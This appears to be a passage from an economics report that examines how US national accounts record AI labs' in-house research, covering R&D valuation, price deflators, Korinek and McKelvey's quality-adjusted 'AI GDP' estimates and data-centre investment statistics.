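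Whether a lab owns or rents its chips makes a larger difference to how much of the production is attributed to the lab. To calculate R&D value added from R&D investment, Guci and colleagues subtract imports of R&D, add exports, and subtract the intermediate inputs used in the research. For the lab with rented chips, $10 billion of investment minus $7 billion of intermediate inputs leaves $3 billion of value added. For the whole country in 2023, R&D value added was $701.8 billion, about 70% of the $1,003.0 billion of R&D investment, and intermediate inputs explain most of the gap. The lab's ratio is only 30% because so much of its budget goes to its cloud supplier. If it switched from owned to rented chips, its R&D value added would fall from $10 billion to $3 billion without any change in its research.

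Before 2013, the accounts did not treat R&D as investment, so the lab's research would have added nothing to GDP instead of $10 billion. With no sales and $7 billion of purchases, the lab with rented chips would have had a value added of −$7 billion. That would have cancelled out the $7 billion earned by the cloud company and its suppliers.

BEA also counts chips that a lab owns in GDP twice, first as investment in equipment when the lab buys them and later through their depreciation, which becomes part of the value of the research. This overlap is normal in a gross measure, and net domestic product removes it by subtracting depreciation. Even if the chips are imported, the services they provide in a US data centre count as American production.

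### When the model does twice as much

Suppose the lab's $3 billion wage bill pays for 6,000 researchers at $500,000 each. In the first year, its model does work that would otherwise take another 6,000 researchers. In the second year, a better model running on the same chips does the work of 12,000. The lab now gets as much done as 18,000 researchers could without AI, up from 12,000. Hiring 6,000 more researchers to do the additional work would have cost $3 billion at the same pay.

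If the lab keeps its staff and its computing bill the same, BEA records $10 billion in both years. The figure changes only if the lab changes what it spends, as in these examples for the lab with rented chips:

| Second year, $ billion | Wages | Computing | Research recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab keeps its budget the same | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Lab dismisses half its researchers | 1.5 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Lab doubles its researchers' pay | 6 | 7 | 13 |
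| Lab rents $3 billion more computing | 3 | 10 | 13 |

The recorded figure is most misleading in the second row, where the lab has 3,000 people and a model that does the work of 12,000. The lab gets 25% more done than in the first year, but BEA records 15% less investment. In the other two rows, some of the improvement could show up in the accounts, because more productive researchers may be able to demand higher pay, and a lab that gets more from its computing may want to buy more of it. In both cases the recorded increase depends on the lab's budget and on the market for researchers and chips, so it could be much larger or smaller than the increase in research.

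All these figures are in current dollars. Real output could still rise on an unchanged $10 billion if the price index that BEA uses for research fell.

BEA would not fully capture a rise in the opportunity cost of keeping chips on research either. If the lab owns the chips, BEA's allowance reflects the price of the equipment and an external rate of return, not the sales the lab has turned down. When the lab rents them, the extra cost appears only if the cloud company raises its rent.

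### Where the figures come from

The National Science Foundation surveys companies' R&D each year, mainly through the Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey. BEA then adjusts the answers to fit its own definitions, for example by replacing the depreciation that companies report with its measure of capital services.

Survey results arrive too late for the quarterly GDP figures, so BEA estimates business R&D in stages. According to BEA's handbook, the first estimate is a judgement about the trend. The second and third use the R&D expenses that publicly traded companies report each quarter and a Census Bureau survey of service firms' revenue. For the most recent full year, BEA uses companies' annual financial statements in a similar way, and it incorporates the National Science Foundation's results when they become available.

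Survey results come out well after the first estimates in the accounts. By 20 February 2026, FRED's *Gross Private Domestic Investment* series had a figure for the last quarter of 2025, which showed private investment in R&D at an annual rate of $886 billion, up 10% on a year earlier. No survey of 2025 spending existed at the time. The latest results reported in SSTI's *Useful Stats*, a series from an American group that promotes regional innovation, are for 2024, when businesses spent $765 billion on R&D.

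The interim method works better for labs that are part of publicly traded companies, such as Google and Meta, because their reported research expenses can influence the quarterly estimates. A privately held lab publishes no such financial reports, so if it tripled its research budget from $10 billion to $30 billion, BEA would probably miss most of the increase until the survey results came in. Even the full $20 billion would be only about 0.07% of American GDP in 2024 ($29,298 billion, according to BEA's *Updated Summary of NIPA Methodologies*, 2025), so probably nobody would notice the gap in the total.

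Companies also have to decide what to report as R&D. NCSES, the National Science Foundation's statistical centre, found that some firms stopped reporting spending that did not meet the definition in the 2023 survey. This lowered the national total and made it hard to compare with earlier years. Labs face many similar decisions about their in-house AI. An agent that tests a new training method is doing R&D, but one that answers routine support requests from engineers may not be.

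Even complete and prompt surveys would not separate a lab's AI from its other research costs. When the National Science Foundation introduced its question about AI-related R&D in 2019, 2,590 companies reported some, but it has not asked the question consistently since. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, April 2026) reported that BEA's product tables still lacked a separate AI category and that any new government data collection would take many years to become usable. Asking about AI-related R&D every year would not be enough either, because every dollar the $10 billion lab spends is AI-related R&D, whether people or AI did the research.

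### The 2025 System of National Accounts

The United Nations and its partner organisations have since revised the international rules. Coyle and Poquiz report that the new version, the 2025 System of National Accounts, classifies AI as a distinct type of software and treats data as an asset. These changes could make AI easier to find in the statistics, but they would do little to reveal in-house use.

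A separate line for AI software would show how much companies invest in it, although statisticians would still normally measure investment in AI that companies build themselves by its cost. BEA classifies software originals for sale as R&D, so unless it changes that rule, the most valuable models might not appear in the AI line. Highfill and colleagues, who are BEA economists, write that they do not view AI itself as a type of asset, although they count AI research and software containing AI as investment.

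The new treatment of data also relies on cost. Coyle and Poquiz describe the recommended method as adding up labour, intermediate inputs and depreciation, plus, for businesses that produce for the market, a mark-up for the future profit that the data should bring. This mark-up is more generous than a standard return on equipment. However, statisticians usually calculate the return to capital by subtracting other costs from the value of output, and they cannot do this for data that a company never sells because they cannot observe its value.

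BEA has begun to test a method for valuing the data that companies produce for their own use. Santiago Calderón (2026), in *Toward Economics Statistics On: Own-Account Data and Databases Assets*, multiplies the number of employees in each occupation by their average wage, the share of their time spent producing data, and a factor for other costs. For example, if 1,000 employees each earned $150,000 and spent 32% of their time on data, and the cost factor was 2, the estimated investment would be 1,000 × $150,000 × 0.32 × 2 = $96 million. If an AI model took over half of the work and the company cut the staff to 500, the estimate would fall to $48 million, just as it would for own-account software.

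The method leaves out data made for R&D, because R&D investment already includes their cost. If workers in an occupation spend 40% of their time producing data, but a fifth of them mainly do R&D, Santiago Calderón reduces the share to 32%. Training data that a lab's model generates for research would therefore remain within the lab's $10 billion. He finds that counting data as an asset would have raised the economy's average annual growth between 2002 and 2024 by 0.07 percentage points.

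The US accounts still follow the 2008 rules. The United Nations has set a target of 2029–2030 for countries to adopt the new ones, but BEA's *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021) commits it to follow international guidelines only "to the extent feasible". BEA took five years, from 2008 to 2013, to adopt the earlier change for R&D, and a similar delay would mean adoption in 2030. It usually makes changes of this size in its comprehensive updates, which come about every five years. The last was in 2023, so the next two would normally fall in 2028 and 2033, both outside the target period.

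## If AI research became ten times more productive, would real GDP show it?

A lab that spends $10 billion a year on research adds $10 billion to nominal GDP, however much the research achieves. Real GDP could still rise, because BEA divides that spending by a price index. If the lab did ten times as much research for the same money, a correct index would fall by 90%, but the index BEA uses would fall by about 1%.

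### How BEA prices research

For most products, statisticians follow the price of the same item over time. *Industry-level Output Price Indexes for R&D* (Robbins, Belay and colleagues, 2012) gives two reasons this is difficult for research. Companies do most research for their own use, so it has no market price, and projects differ too much to provide a standard unit.

The usual substitute is an input-cost index, which tracks the cost of researchers, materials and equipment. Suppose wages make up 60% of research costs and rise by 5%, while other costs rise by 2%. The index then rises by 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8%. If spending on research also rises by 3.8%, recorded real research stays the same, even if researchers made twice as many discoveries. Recorded real research can grow only when companies use more inputs, which amounts to assuming that research productivity never changes. Copeland,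 Medeiros and Robbins (2007) noted in *Estimating Prices for R&D Investment in the 2007 R&D Satellite Account* that counting R&D as investment then has almost no effect on real GDP.

Robbins and colleagues proposed a correction:

ΔP = ΔW − ΔA

Here ΔP is growth in the price of research, ΔW is growth in input costs, and ΔA is growth in the productivity of research. For pharmaceutical research in 2007, input costs rose by an estimated 4.1%. Subtracting productivity growth of 0.4% gives a price increase of 3.7%.

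Nobody observes ΔA, and estimates of it conflict. Robbins and colleagues cite Corrado, Goodridge and Haskel, who found that the price of research in Britain fell by 7.5% a year over more than two decades, which implies rapid productivity gains. Counts of new drugs suggest that pharmaceutical research became less productive. Robbins and colleagues considered borrowing a figure from a similar industry, such as engineering or software publishing, but those industries' trends differed so much that the choice would have been arbitrary. They settled on TFP growth for the whole private nonfarm business sector, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) then called multifactor productivity, and described this as a second-best solution.

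BEA appears to follow the same general approach today. BEA's handbook describes its R&D deflators as input-cost indexes adjusted for productivity. It does not name the productivity series used for most R&D, but it names the BLS index for R&D at software publishers and computer-design firms. A September 2025 summary of methods describes the R&D deflator more briefly, as a cost index based mainly on average wages in selected industries. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) lists new deflators for consumer software, legal services and portfolio management, but none for R&D or in-house software.

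### A tenfold gain at the $10 billion lab

The example lab spends $3 billion on staff and $7 billion on computing. In the second year, its budget, its pay rates and the price of computing stay the same, but a better model makes its research ten times more productive. Economy-wide TFP grows by 1%.

| Price index for research | Index in year 2 (year 1 = 100) | Recorded real research, $ billion | Growth |
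|---|---|---|---|
| Input costs only | 100 | 10.0 | 0% |
| Input costs minus economy-wide TFP growth | 99 | 10.1 | 1% |
| Correct index | 10 | 100.0 | 900% |

BEA would record the 1% growth in the second row even if the lab's research had stagnated. According to BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), TFP in the private nonfarm business sector rose by 0.8% in 2025, so using that year's figure, BEA would record 0.8% growth in the lab's research.

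The lab's gain could affect the adjustment only by raising TFP for the whole economy. BLS calculates TFP partly from BEA's estimates of GDP, which already include the lab's research at its recorded value. Because the calculation is circular, the gain would have to raise measured output elsewhere, probably through a product that customers buy, before it could lower the price index for research. BEA would then spread the gain over all R&D, including research at drug companies and carmakers.

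Recorded research responds much more to pay. If this lab alone doubled its researchers' pay, its spending would rise to $13 billion. BEA's index would hardly change, because it uses average wages across whole industries, so recorded real research would rise by about 31%. If every research employer doubled pay, the index would rise too and cancel much of the increase. Both results would be the same whatever the researchers discovered.

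An index for research in general also matches an AI lab's costs poorly. Robbins and colleagues found that, at companies specialising in scientific research, wages made up 38% of costs between 1997 and 2007, materials 15%, depreciation 6%, and other costs, such as utilities, travel and overheads, 41%. The lab in the example spends 70% of its budget on computing. If the price of computing fell by 30%, the lab's input costs would fall by 21%, and the same $10 billion would buy about 27% more inputs. An index that gives computing a small weight would miss most of that increase, even if research productivity stayed the same.

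### In-house software

For own-account software, BEA uses its price index for custom software, which combines a quality-adjusted price index for packaged software with a cost index. The cost index covers programmers' wages and purchased inputs, and BEA adjusts it for productivity, relying mainly on the BLS index. BEA uses the same combination for R&D at software publishers and computer-design firms, so it may well apply to some AI labs, depending on how statisticians classify them.

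AI could affect the index through its packaged-software part. If AI made all software cheaper to write, competition would probably lower the prices of programs on sale, and BEA's index would fall. But a productivity gain confined to labs that write programs only for themselves would not change those prices or this part of the index.

The wage part of the cost index can move in the wrong direction. If AI makes programmers more productive and employers raise their pay as a result, the index rises, and BEA counts part of the raise as inflation.

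In the earlier example, a company uses AI agents to write the same software with 100 programmers instead of 200, and BEA's count of their wages falls from $30 million to $15 million. If both parts of the index have equal weight, packaged software becomes 3% cheaper, wages stay flat and economy-wide TFP grows by 1%, the index falls by 2%. Recorded real software is then $15.3 million (15 ÷ 0.98), a drop of 49%. The index would have had to fall by half to show that the amount of software had not changed.

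BEA's software indexes have recently moved far less than that. FRED's *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* shows the index for own-account software falling from 95.9 in 2019 to 89.8 in 2023, with no annual change much above 3%. FRED's *Private fixed investment, chained price index* shows the index for all software, including packaged programs, falling about 3% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. In 2024, real investment grew by 5.4% in own-account software and by 1.4% in R&D, according to BEA data republished by DBnomics, a statistics database. The method would have produced similar figures whether or not AI had a large effect on research, so they are not evidence that the effect was small.

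### What a perfect deflator would add to GDP

Now suppose BEA somehow knew the correct price of the lab's research, and nothing else changed in the economy. In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one, the lab's $10 billion is one three-thousandth of GDP.

The effect on real GDP depends on which year's prices statisticians use to add research to the rest of the economy. At year 1 prices, the research is worth $10 billion in year 1 and $100 billion in year 2. At year 2 prices, which are 90% lower for research, it is worth $1 billion in year 1 and $10 billion in year 2. The rest of the economy is worth $29,990 billion in both years at either set of prices.

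- Growth at old prices: (29,990 + 100) ÷ (29,990 + 10) = 1.0030, or 0.30%
- Growth at new prices: (29,990 + 10) ÷ (29,990 + 1) = 1.0003, or 0.03%

Old prices give a large weight to research because they date from when it was expensive. New prices give it a small weight because it has become cheap. BEA (2026) uses a Fisher index for GDP, which avoids choosing between them by taking the geometric mean of the two results:

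√(1.0030 × 1.0003) = 1.00165

Real GDP growth would therefore be 0.165 percentage points higher, for example about 2.7% instead of 2.5%. Nobody could tell from total GDP that a lab had become ten times more productive, although the separate figure for R&D would show a clear jump.

A slower improvement would add even less. BEA chains its index by calculating growth between each pair of neighbouring periods with those periods' prices, then multiplying the results. If the tenfold gain came in two equal steps, research would grow by a factor of about 3.16 each year. Each step would add about 0.047 points to growth, for a total of 0.095 over two years. The total is smaller because the price of research has already fallen when the second step begins, so each unit has a lower weight.

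GDP weights each activity by what people spend on it. This is reasonable for a measure of total output, but it means that a huge change in a small activity has a small effect on GDP. The table shows how many percentage points the research gain would add to GDP growth in one year, first with a perfect deflator and then with BEA's method and 1% TFP growth.

| Annual spending on research | Research doubles, perfect deflator | Research rises tenfold, perfect deflator | Either gain, BEA's method |
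|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.025 | 0.165 | 0.0003 |
| $100 billion | 0.25 | 1.64 | 0.003 |

Better price measurement would make GDP a useful warning if labs together spent $100 billion and all became ten times more productive in a year, though not for a single $10 billion lab. In the $100 billion case, GDP growth would rise by 1.64 percentage points with a perfect deflator, and economists would certainly look for the cause. BEA's method would not show this increase.

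Past R&D figures show the same weak link between the deflator and total GDP. Robbins and colleagues calculated growth from 1998 to 2007 with three price indexes for business R&D:

| Price index for R&D | Annual growth of real R&D | R&D's contribution to annual GDP growth, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Input costs | 2.8% | 0.03 |
| Input costs minus economy-wide TFP growth | 4.1% | 0.06 |
| Prices of R&D-intensive industries' products | 5.5% | 0.10 |

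The choice of index almost doubled the measured growth of research but changed measured GDP growth by only 0.07 percentage points a year. That comparison covered all business R&D, which is far more research than one AI lab does.

### Other ways to price research

Economists have tried several alternatives to input costs. The simplest is a general deflator such as the GDP price index, which the National Science Foundation used for its R&D figures when Robbins and colleagues wrote. If general prices rose by 2% and the lab kept its budget at $10 billion, recorded research would fall by about 2%. A general deflator contains no information about research, so it would miss the entire tenfold gain.

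An output-price deflator assumes that the price of research moves with the prices of the products that come from it. For the experimental R&D account of 2007, Copeland and colleagues combined the prices of thirteen R&D-intensive industries. Suppose AI services had a 2% weight in such an index and their quality-adjusted price fell by 90%, while all other prices stayed flat. The index would fall by 1.8%, and recorded research would rise by 1.8%. A separate index for AI would respond far more strongly, but only if labs sold the improved models, because models kept in-house would have no prices to measure.

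The theory behind output prices is also shaky for AI. Copeland and colleagues define the price of an idea as the extra profit it would bring a company that bought it. An idea for a better product tends to raise both this profit and the product's price, but an idea that cuts production costs raises the profit while lowering the product's price. Copeland and colleagues assumed that most industrial research aims at better products. Much AI research both improves products and cuts costs, since a more efficient algorithm can produce a better model or the same model with less computing. If a research price index falls along with AI prices, measured research might therefore rise because AI products became cheaper, even if the ideas behind them did not.

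A profit-based deflator is meant to measure the value of ideas directly. Copeland and colleagues took an industry's output and subtracted purchased inputs, wages and a normal return on physical capital. They attributed the remainder to R&D and treated changes in its five-year average as changes in the price of research. They preferred this method in theory but rejected it because the results for several industries were too volatile to believe. The remainder also includes profits unrelated to research.

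The profit-based method could show an AI lab's real research falling just as the research began to pay off. Suppose the profits that statisticians attribute to AI research had been steady for four years and doubled in the fifth. The five-year average would rise by 20%, and so would the price index. If BEA still valued the research at its $10 billion cost, recorded real research would fall by 17% (10 ÷ 1.2 = 8.3). The method treats higher profits as a rise in the price of ideas, so it works only if the nominal figure also reflects the ideas' value. For a lab with no sales, the method would only compare one year's losses with another's.

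Economists can also estimate research productivity from its effect on other industries, as Corrado, Goodridge and Haskel did for Britain. If BEA assumed that research became 7.5% cheaper every year, the lab's recorded output would grow by about 8%. That is closer to the truth than 1%, but the 7.5% is a long-run average and would be the same even in a year when research productivity stagnated. Robbins and colleagues considered the approach unsuitable for the national accounts, which have to reflect changes in prices and productivity more quickly.

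Patent counts at least measure something that researchers produce. Robbins and colleagues describe a price index by Copeland and Fixler that combines patents with employment in the research-services industry. It rose by 2.3% a year, while the Robbins index for that industry rose by 1.7%, so it implied slower growth in real research. But patent data arrive several years late, and a few patents are worth far more than the rest. A lab that keeps its methods secret would not appear in the data.

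### What would count as ten times as much research?

All these calculations assume that somebody can tell when research output has risen tenfold. One objection is that research has no known value until people use it. In the theory of Copeland and colleagues, the price of an idea depends on the profits it will bring and on how soon a better idea replaces it. A lab cannot know either of these things when it finishes an experiment.

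The objection matters because a lab could do ten times as much work without producing ten times as much useful knowledge. Agents might run ten times as many experiments but mostly test minor variations. If the results were worth only twice as much as before, the correct price index would fall by half instead of 90%, and GDP growth would rise by 0.025 points. At the other extreme, one experiment could reveal a training method worth more than all the rest. Copeland and colleagues warn that their method suits small improvements on existing ideas and would produce substantial errors for a revolutionary one.

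Statisticians can value an investment even when its future is uncertain. They count a new office building at its current price, although nobody knows whether it will find tenants, because buyers have already priced in that risk. In-house research has no such buyers. However, statisticians do not need to value every experiment correctly. Robbins and colleagues describe real R&D as a broad average over valuable discoveries and complete failures, so a reasonable estimate for a lab's research as a whole would be enough.

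The objection therefore supports a wide range of estimates for the lab's research growth, but it gives no reason to choose 1%. Pharmaceutical research shows that the same adjustment can also overstate growth. The number of new drugs approved per dollar of research appears to have declined after 1996, although the decline looks smaller after adjusting for the drugs' quality. Robbins and colleagues nevertheless added economy-wide productivity growth to pharmaceutical research, but they advised caution about the result.

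## How fast would the AI sector appear to grow if its quality gains were counted?

BEA's price index for research hardly responds to progress in AI, so the economists Korinek and McKelvey (2026) tried measuring AI with price indexes specific to it. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, they estimate that American AI production grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. Spending on AI computing grew by about 144% a year, so most of the estimated growth comes from the adjustment for quality.

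Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia, and Patrick McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI lab Anthropic. He discloses this in the paper and states that he did the research in his posts at the university and the Peterson Institute for International Economics. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in his newsletter, Import AI, that most of the work predates Korinek's joining the company. According to *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026), Korinek was leading Anthropic's research on transformative AI by September 2026. An AI lab might welcome the finding that its industry is growing much faster than official figures show, but Korinek and McKelvey set out their main assumptions, so readers can change them and see how the result changes.

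### From electricity to spending

Korinek and McKelvey start from projections of data centres' electricity use, which the research firm SemiAnalysis published in 2024. They convert the electricity into hours of chip use, using the known power draw of each type of AI chip and an estimate of each type's share of the stock. They then multiply the hours for each type by its hourly rental price. For example, if a data centre used a million kilowatt-hours and each chip drew one kilowatt, it would supply a million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would be $2 million of computing.

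This method has two advantages for studying in-house use. It treats every chip as rented, so the result does not depend on whether a lab owns its chips. It also starts from computing instead of sales, so the total includes AI that companies give away or use themselves.

| United States | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing, $ billion | 37 | 90 | 219 |
| Computing capacity, million H100 equivalents | 1.1 | 3.4 | 10.7 |

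The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. Capacity grew faster than spending because newer chips do more work per dollar. The two rows imply that a unit of computing became about 22% cheaper each year. As a check, Korinek and McKelvey estimated spending from chip sales. Those estimates cover the whole world and show faster growth (291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025), but Korinek and McKelvey consider the two methods consistent after allowing for the difference in coverage.

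Counting a chip's arithmetic operations misses improvements in memory and in the connections between chips. The omission may be large. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity to run AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Adjusting for quality

Korinek and McKelvey next divide the computing between inference for users and research, which here includes training, experiments and generating training data. They found very little data on the split, so they assume that each takes half.

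For inference, Korinek and McKelvey use OpenRouter prices collected in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models, and sellers charge by the token, roughly a fragment of a word. Korinek and McKelvey group models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and track the lowest price in each group from month to month. The resulting index falls by 97% a year, so a dollar buys 35 times as many tokens at the same level of ability. However, models' answers to benchmark questions have become about 2.2 times longer each year, so a dollar buys only 16 times as many answers (35 ÷ 2.2). The price per answer therefore falls by 94% a year.

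For research, Korinek and McKelvey rely on *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. At this rate, the same amount of computing achieves 2.8 times as much as it did a year earlier (2 to the power of 12/8). Korinek and McKelvey round this to three.

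| 2024 | Growth before adjustment | Quality gain | Growth after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | × 2.45 (spending) | × 16 | × 39, or 3,798% |
| Research | × 3.12 (capacity) | × 2.8 | × 8.8, or 782% |

The average of the two growth rates is 2,290%. The same calculation for 2025 gives 2,271%.

A simple average gives the faster-growing half a lot of weight, much as old prices did in the example of the $30 trillion economy. Combining the same two rates for 2024 with a Fisher index would give growth of about 1,750%.

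The growth estimate also depends on the assumed split of computing between research and inference. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, so research took 60%. If research took the same share nationally, AI production would have grown by about 1,970% in 2025. But Epoch AI says most AI computing probably takes place outside the leading labs, so a single lab is a poor guide to the national split.

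### Is the quality adjustment too large?

The choice of price index for inference makes a much bigger difference. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) used prices from across the market instead of following the cheapest model at each level of ability. It estimated each model's ability from benchmark scores and calculated how the price per token changed for a given ability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year (95% confidence interval 10% to 59%), though it did not fall at all in the last seven months.

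If the price fell by 40% a year, a dollar would buy 1.7 times as much as the year before, instead of 16 times. Inference output would then have grown by about 300% in 2025, or by about 80% after the same allowance for longer answers. Averaging either figure with the growth in research gives total AI production growth of between about 440% and 550%.

Zhu's work also contains evidence for a faster fall. For 56 models with data on usage in 2025, an index that gave more weight to popular models fell by about 95%, very close to Korinek and McKelvey's figure. Zhu also cites a study by Epoch AI, which found that the cost of the cheapest way to complete a task fell thirteenfold a year. The evidence is therefore consistent with growth anywhere from a few hundred per cent to more than 2,000%, and even the low end is well above the growth in spending.

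Economists at the US Federal Reserve decided not to publish a price series for AI services because much of the pricing is proprietary and large customers may not pay the posted rates (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*). A better model may cost more per token but need fewer tokens for a task, so comparing token prices without adjusting for quality can mislead.

All these indexes assume that benchmark scores are related to economic value. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link is uncertain, since models that do very well on tests are only starting to become broadly useful. They add that people may use a powerful model for a simple task or for one that brings little benefit. Demirer and colleagues, who supplied the prices, caution that a rise from 20 to 21 on a benchmark scale may not be worth the same as a rise from 60 to 61.

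The economics blog Conversable Economist makes the related criticism that quality adjustments follow what producers make and do not directly measure what buyers think it is worth. Extra speed and ability may be very valuable up to a point and much less valuable beyond it. If a company uses AI to sort its post and the model already gets 99% right, a model that can also prove theorems is worth almost nothing extra to that company, but the price index would still count it as a large improvement.

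This criticism applies less to a lab's own research, where extra ability may remain useful for longer. For example, a model that can prove theorems might well find a better training algorithm.

### AI as an island

To measure what AI contributes to the economy, Korinek and McKelvey imagine that every data centre and AI research lab sits on an island and that all human workers live elsewhere. The island imports electricity and labour from the human economy and exports AI services to it. The models it trains count as investment. "AI GDP" is the value of the island's final products minus its imports.

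| AI GDP in 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Research computing | 109.6 |
| AI services | 164.4 |
| Minus electricity | −11.9 |
| Minus labour for AI services | −11.0 |
| Minus data-centre labour | −0.4 |
| Total | 250.7 |

Imported chips cancel out of the total, as they do in ordinary GDP. Several of the other figures are rough. Korinek and McKelvey assume that the labour needed to provide AI services costs 10% as much as the computing, and that companies sell the services for 1.5 times the cost of the computing, though they have little information on actual profit margins. The total is similar to the revenue of American scheduled passenger airlines.

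After adjustment for quality, AI GDP grew by 2,600% in 2024 and 2,658% in 2025. It grew faster than AI production because the imports subtracted from production to calculate it grew more slowly. Measured in 2023 dollars, AI GDP reached $31.2 trillion in 2025, more than all of American GDP in 2024. This figure mainly shows how expensive today's AI would have been in 2023. It is not a sensible estimate of the sector's economic importance, because customers would never have bought so much AI at 2023 prices.

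The effect on national GDP growth is far smaller than 2,600% because AI GDP was only about 0.35% of American GDP in 2024. Businesses also buy most AI services as intermediate inputs, so better services raise GDP only if those businesses produce more. As an upper bound, Korinek and McKelvey calculate that the quality gain would have added 2 percentage points to American growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025 if all of it had passed into final goods and services.

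The true effect was probably well below the bound. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on productivity growth had so far appeared small. Korinek himself told Cole that "from big macro perspectives, you can't really see AI anywhere yet".

A reader of Import AI objected that GDP is a trailing indicator, meant to show whether a predicted transformation is happening. Korinek and McKelvey would accept much of this. They offer AI GDP as a supplement to ordinary GDP and do not claim that errors in measuring AI already change the headline figures much.

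For now, the price of AI falls almost as fast as its quality-adjusted output grows, which keeps the sector's revenue fairly small. If AI becomes able to replace workers, buyers may compare its price with wages instead of with the price of last year's model. The price might then stop falling, and growth in AI production could quickly begin to raise GDP.

### Would it detect faster research inside the labs?

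When a lab uses its own AI for research, the service stays within the AI sector. As in the official accounts, it is counted only through its cost, which here is part of the cost of research computing.

The island's output excludes researchers' wages, which avoids one fault in the official method. When the lab with $7 billion of rented computing dismissed half its researchers, BEA recorded 15% less research, but on the island that lab's research would stay at $7 billion.

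But a lab's own use of AI adds less to the island's GDP than sales do. Suppose a lab takes $1 billion of computing away from customers and uses it for research. The island loses $1.5 billion of exports, saves $0.1 billion on labour and gains research valued at $1 billion. AI GDP falls by $0.4 billion, even if the research leads to a major discovery.

Adjusting for quality would not detect an acceleration in research, because the adjustment assumes that research improves at a fixed rate. Suppose AI agents had sped up research so much in 2025 that algorithmic efficiency rose tenfold instead of 2.8-fold. Research output, as Korinek and McKelvey define it, would have grown by about 3,040%. Their method would still have shown 788%, as it would if algorithms had not improved at all. BEA's adjustment has the same weakness because it also assumes a fixed gain, of about 1% a year instead of 180%.

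Re-estimating the trend could reveal the acceleration, but a long-run average would hide most of it. If efficiency rose 2.8-fold in each of eleven years and tenfold in the twelfth, the average annual gain would be 3.1-fold. The increase from 2.8-fold to 3.1-fold would be too small to notice, given the uncertainty in the original estimate. Ho and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months for each halving, which corresponds to an annual gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

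Algorithmic efficiency may not improve at a steady rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains at 2023 levels of computing, measured on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers. To detect an acceleration, statisticians would need frequent new estimates of algorithmic efficiency that covered only recent progress.

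Korinek and McKelvey's assumption of an equal split between research and inference hides changes in how labs use their chips. It would miss OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research computing that goes to internal coding inference, because that increase happened entirely within the research half. It would also miss a shift in computing from customers to research, unless they replaced the assumption with data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) provides estimates of how five of the largest AI developers divide their computing between research, training and inference.

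But better data on how labs split computing between research and inference could make the measure more misleading, because the AI sector could appear to slow down just as labs put more effort into improving their models. Inference has a much larger quality adjustment than research, so moving chips into research lowers measured growth. If research had gone from half of all computing to three quarters during 2024, measured AI production would have grown by about 1,540% instead of 2,290%.

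The price index for inference is the part most likely to register faster progress, since it uses recent market prices. But it cannot cover models that a lab keeps in-house, and even a released model may not affect it at first. When a new model is good enough to need its own group, Korinek and McKelvey add that group a month later and count only the price changes that follow, so the gain in ability has no effect on the index until someone sells the same ability for less.

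That seller may well be a different company. Demirer and colleagues found that open models, which any company with enough chips can run, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar scores, but accounted for less than 30% of the tokens that customers used. An index of the lowest prices probably depends heavily on these models. It could fall quickly because rivals had copied an old advance, without reflecting the leading labs' newest work.

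## Would investment and trade figures reveal the build-up?

Korinek and McKelvey could include AI that labs use themselves because they started from computing instead of sales. Official investment and import figures offer a similar starting point. Even a lab with no customers, like Lab B, needs chips that somebody has to buy, so its growth should add to both figures.

### Where a data centre appears in the accounts

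BEA counts data centres as investment but has no separate line for AI. Economists have to estimate total AI investment from several categories, all of which also include non-AI investment. The table draws on the indicators that Soto and colleagues recommend for tracking AI investment.

| Part of the data centre | Category in the statistics | What else the category includes |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and the AI chips inside them | Computers and peripheral equipment | Office computers |
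| Building | Data-centre construction (Census Bureau) | Data centres for ordinary web services |
| Power supply | Power facilities | Electrical work for factories and utilities |
| Networking equipment | Communication equipment | Mobile phones, broadcasting equipment |

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) estimates that a rack of servers with 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install. The rack itself accounts for two thirds of this, and the rest pays for land, the building, electrical systems and cooling.

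To separate AI servers from ordinary computers, Epoch AI projects the 2015–2022 trend in computer investment as a share of GDP and attributes any spending above the trend to AI. If the trend implied 0.5% of GDP and companies spent 1.1%, AI would account for the remaining 0.6%. The result is too low if companies have cut back on ordinary computers to pay for AI, and too high if they have bought more of both. Epoch AI then adds data-centre construction and its own estimate of spending on networking.

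Using this method, *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) estimates that AI infrastructure made up about 0.8% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly $250 billion a year. Computing infrastructure of all kinds made up about 1.5%, compared with an average of 0.7% between 2015 and 2022. The economics newsletter Apricitas instead counts all investment in data centres, computers and software, which comes to more than $1 trillion a year, or about 3.5% of GDP. Most of that is software, much of which has little to do with AI.

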